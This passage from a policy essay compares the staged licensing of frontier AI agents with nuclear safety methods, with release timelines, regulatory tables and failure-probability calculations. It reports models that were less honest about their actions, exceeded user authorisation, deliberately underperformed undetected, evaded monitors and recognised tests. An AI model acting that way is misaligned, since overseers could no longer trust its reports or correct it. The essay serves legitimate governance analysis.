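| September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but gave its advanced cybersecurity functions only to a group of testers | OpenAI | Safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough |
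| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI | More safety and security work |
| 28 September | OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | More deception, and more action beyond what users had authorised |
| November | Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training to January 2027 | Anthropic | Stronger security and alignment |

The restricted release of Astra is the clearest example of staging by scope. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had reached the "Critical" level of the company's own Preparedness Framework. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. In early August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level,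 and it tightened its controls without waiting for proof. It planned to give access to the testers first, then widen it through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work.

The framework defines the capability fairly precisely, but the test for release is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI reported that, in tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, but did not say what percentage would have been too low. A nuclear applicant, by contrast, knows before testing begins that it must show 10⁻³.

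OpenAI also used an internal criterion when it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and on staying within the user's instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The case shows that an internal review can stop a release even a few weeks after the previous model came out, when a delay is costly, but nobody outside OpenAI can check what threshold the review applied.

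Anthropic's delay had a different origin. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted it. Both companies kept releasing frontier models in the meantime. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

In most of these cases, the company seeking approval also decided whether to grant it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. The comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes similar arrangements elsewhere, such as Google DeepMind's safety councils. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, conceded in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and he asked Congress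 for mandatory national requirements and independent assessment.

### Whether anyone could have refused

The June order is the closest thing to a refused licence. The Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Less than three weeks later, the Commerce Secretary announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. Mythos 5 returned only to vetted American organisations. Neither side explained what technical changes had secured the approval, so the next applicant could not learn from it what changes to make.

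Ordinary AI law gave regulators less power over a release. The main rules in force in December 2026 compare as follows.

| Law | Approval before release | Independent audit | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | No | No | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | No, but the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model | Not required by the Act; a voluntary code asks for outside evaluation in many cases | Developers notify the Commission, document the model and report serious incidents |
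| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | In effect yes, for many services offered to the public | A security assessment before launch | Filing with the regulator |

The Chinese assessment focuses on what content a service may produce, so it is a poor model for judging whether an agent will act within its authority. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Two Californian bills on independent assessors and AI auditors had passed the legislature by 9 September, when Lehane announced OpenAI's support for them. As Lehane describes them, neither would require a licence. Developers should check whether the governor signed them.

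In September, no American law required OpenAI to get permission before releasing Astra. The Commerce Department could have tried another export-control order, and the European Commission could have acted once the model was on sale in Europe. Mowshowitz reports that later that month Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards. None of these is a routine hold point, where the company must produce evidence before proceeding.

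### Six assumptions behind the nuclear method

Licensing a protection system begins with a defined function. The high-pressure trip can go wrong in only two ways, but an agent can produce any sequence of words and commands, and some harmful outputs are not errors. A model that finds a security flaw on request has done what the user asked, and whether that is harmful depends on who the user is. The definition of a safety case that Feakins and colleagues use also ties it to a given context, but customers buy a general-purpose model because it works in contexts the developer never considered.

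The same freedom makes it hard to write an operational profile. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that people discover what a general-purpose technology is for by using it. Attackers also search for inputs that make the system fail and then repeat them, so a low average failure rate gives little protection against them. OpenAI's figure of 91.5 per cent is an average over one set of test requests. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts at that rate, at least one would get past the model about 59 per cent of the time, though other safeguards might still stop it.

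A service record also has to describe the version now in use, and developers cannot assume that a new release will behave like the last. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more inclined to exceed its instructions, so the earlier model's record would have been misleading evidence for approving it. Freezing a version is technically easy. But Ball points out that companies earn back much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so a long stage on a frozen version could take up most of the model's commercial life.

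Nuclear plants use an independent system to limit the harm from an unforeseen failure. The usual equivalent for an AI agent is a monitor. OpenAI's monitors examine the model's internal activity, its actions and its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than the previous model to write down incriminating information, and better at controlling what it writes. The monitor therefore depends partly on the honesty of the model it is watching, much as a backup shutdown system would depend on a plant's main computer if it took its pressure reading from there. Cutting a model off from the internet is a more independent barrier. OpenAI now considers this the responsible way to train frontier models, but few customers would want an agent that couldn't reach anything outside its own computer.

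Staged approval also depends on someone noticing the failures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened. The company has since set a goal of raising an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That would be a large improvement, but only for behaviour that the monitors can detect. OpenAI did better with a model built for long tasks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by staff revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and restored access to a limited group. This is the best evidence so far that a small first stage can reveal faults before customers encounter them.

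Finally, the system must behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. A reactor trip program cannot recognise a test rig, except through accidental differences such as frequent restarts, but language models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the leading models of the time could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though less well than people could. Models have improved greatly since then. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, Astra could also deliberately underperform without being caught. OpenAI stresses that its testers had pushed the model to evade monitoring, and that overall Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

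If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind do not help, just as they could not settle the assessor's doubt about a protection system's test rig. The doubt should be much larger for a general-purpose model. Observing real use partly avoids the problem, but an agent may also behave differently when it suspects that someone is watching, or when it gets a rare opportunity that the first users never gave it.

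### An agent released to 100 organisations

Suppose a developer gives an agent to 100 organisations, and each sets it 50 tasks a day. After 60 days the agent has completed 300,000 tasks without a serious failure, which the regulator defined in advance as destroying a customer's data or entering a system without permission. The developer now wants to expand.

The assessor can apply the stage-sizing formula used for the shuttles once she states P, her confidence before release that the agent has no fault that could cause such a failure. A P of 0.9 might be reasonable for a simple safety monitor, but she might choose 0.3 for a general-purpose agent.

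| Next stage | Tasks | Worst-case chance of a serious failure, P = 0.9 | P = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 organisations for 6 more days | 30,000 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| 200 organisations for 30 days | 300,000 | 2.6% | 29% |
| 1,000 organisations for 60 days | 3 million | 7.3% | 60% |

At P = 0.3, a clean record of 300,000 tasks does not justify even doubling the total. To bring the chance of failure down to about 2.5 per cent, the next stage could be only a twentieth as long as the record, which is three more days with the same customers. The table also assumes that later organisations use the agent as the first 100 did. Developers usually choose their first customers for competence and goodwill, so the true risk could be higher.

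Even 0.3 may be too high an estimate of P. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. It was still flagged, though, and P is the chance of having no such fault. The flagged behaviour may be less serious than the failures in the example. But even a simulation with no flags would show only that the rate of serious misbehaviour was below about one in 18,000 tasks, at 95 per cent confidence. The 100 organisations would set 18,000 tasks in under four days.

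Better examination could raise P, the assessor's confidence. If P starts at 30 per cent, and examiners who would catch 80 per cent of serious faults find none, it rises to 68 per cent. The worst-case chance of failure in a stage as long as the record then falls from 29 per cent to about 10 per cent. If the examiners would catch only 20 per cent of serious faults, P rises to 35 per cent and the chance of failure falls to 26 per cent. Examiners can estimate their catch rate by planting faults, as with a conventional program. OpenAI's adversarial tests were close to this, since testers asked for hidden misbehaviour and then checked whether the monitors would see it. The monitors missed the deliberate underperformance and some of the sabotage. An examination of Astra's reasoning that finds no hidden misbehaviour should therefore raise P only a little for this kind of fault.

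Proof would be stronger evidence. Engineers can verify a small conventional program that controls an agent's permissions, but nobody can yet prove comparable properties of the model itself. Amodei hopes researchers will learn to see inside a model well enough to tell what it is doing, which could one day play the role that static analysis plays for code. OpenAI also wants ways to audit alignment without relying on the model's written reasoning. Until someone measures how often such methods catch faults, an assessor has no good basis for a P near 0.9.

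### Objections and replies

Staged approval may give false assurance. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that the major laboratories already test their models and use outside testers, and he doubts that such tests will have any force. A company could write one document to comply with a reporting rule and another for its own use. He adds that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

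GPT-6.1 Astra failed its review and stayed off the market, so supporters can fairly dispute the claim that reviews never stop anything. But this is a single case, and the company set both the test and the pass mark. A regulator could reduce the danger by publishing the criterion before a stage begins and having the evaluators report to it directly. It should also expect pressure to approve a model that has already been trained, like the pressure the Canadian regulator felt at Darlington over a finished reactor.

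Other critics point to the release of weights. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it unseen. The developer cannot halt it or return it to an earlier stage, and nobody can count the tasks or the failures. In the formula, publication is a next stage that never ends, so the worst-case chance of a failure is 1 − P, which is 70 per cent at P = 0.3. Lehane replies that most open models compete on cost and convenience rather than at the frontier, and that rules for frontier safety should not become rules against open models. This is reasonable for today's weaker models, but he also expects open models to approach today's frontier, so a capability that a regulator has restricted in one company's model may be freely available a year or two later. Staging then gives defenders time to prepare but does not contain the capability.

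Ball objects that rules lag behind models, and wrote in June 2026 that a standard issued the next day might be irrelevant by September. The NRC's design acceptance criteria dealt with a slower version of this problem. Lehane's capability-based rules and Amodei's extendable waiting period are similar attempts to write a procedure that outlasts any one model, but nobody has agreed on the pass mark such a procedure needs.

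Licensing may also favour large companies. Lehane wants the rules to cover only the handful of well-funded laboratories at the frontier, which would exempt small developers until they catch up. A small developer that did so would then face costs that its larger rivals can bear more easily. For example, monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use that OpenAI monitors. Established companies should get only a limited advantage from their service records, because most of the evidence for each new model has to come from that model's own use.

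Ball worries more about who may use the models. He argues that if only a few approved organisations have access, power will concentrate in groups that are already powerful. Altman made a related complaint in June, saying he accepted safety testing but disliked the government "picking the customers". Published criteria for access would partly address these concerns. The June restrictions had none, and Ball believes the administration itself did not know what it would accept.

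### What a regulator would have to restrict

The nuclear method becomes usable again if the developer gives up some of the agent's generality. Consider an agent that handles a company's invoices.

| What to restrict | Example | What the assessor gains | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The agent matches invoices to orders and proposes payments | A short list of wrong outputs and a realistic test profile | Help with disputes, contracts and unusual bills |
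| Permissions | A conventional program allows at most 20 payments a day of up to £500 each, and only to suppliers already on file | A maximum loss of £10,000 a day, whatever the model does | Staff still handle large payments and new suppliers |
| Users | Only trained accounts staff can give it instructions | Fewer hostile requests, and people who will report mistakes | Suppliers and other departments cannot use it directly |
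| Tools | No web browser and no ability to run code | The agent has no route to other organisations' systems | It cannot check a supplier's website or automate a new task |

The permission limit does the most for safety because it works however the model behaves. Restricting users gives less protection than it appears to, because invoices come from outside the company and could contain text written to mislead the agent. The company would also have to freeze the model version and test every replacement. It could then collect evidence quickly. If accountants checked 3,000 proposed payments and found none wrong, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 similar payments would be wrong.

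Such an agent is safe enough to assess mainly because it can do so little. An ordinary program might match most of the invoices just as well, and a nuclear plant licensee would have to explain why it had not used one. The lighter restrictions on Astra preserve much more of its usefulness, but OpenAI still expects its checks to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security. Ball adds that developers need large-scale use to learn which safeguards are too strict, and that investors have paid for data centres assuming a worldwide market.

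A regulator could approve bounded uses one at a time without licensing the general-purpose model itself. This would suit hospitals, banks and power plants, which already answer to regulators who understand the work. It would not cover a person who uses the same model at home for something harmful, or a model that causes harm while its developer is still training it. For models in training, the only hold points are inside the developer's laboratory, and a regulator could enforce them only if it had evaluators there with the authority to stop the work.
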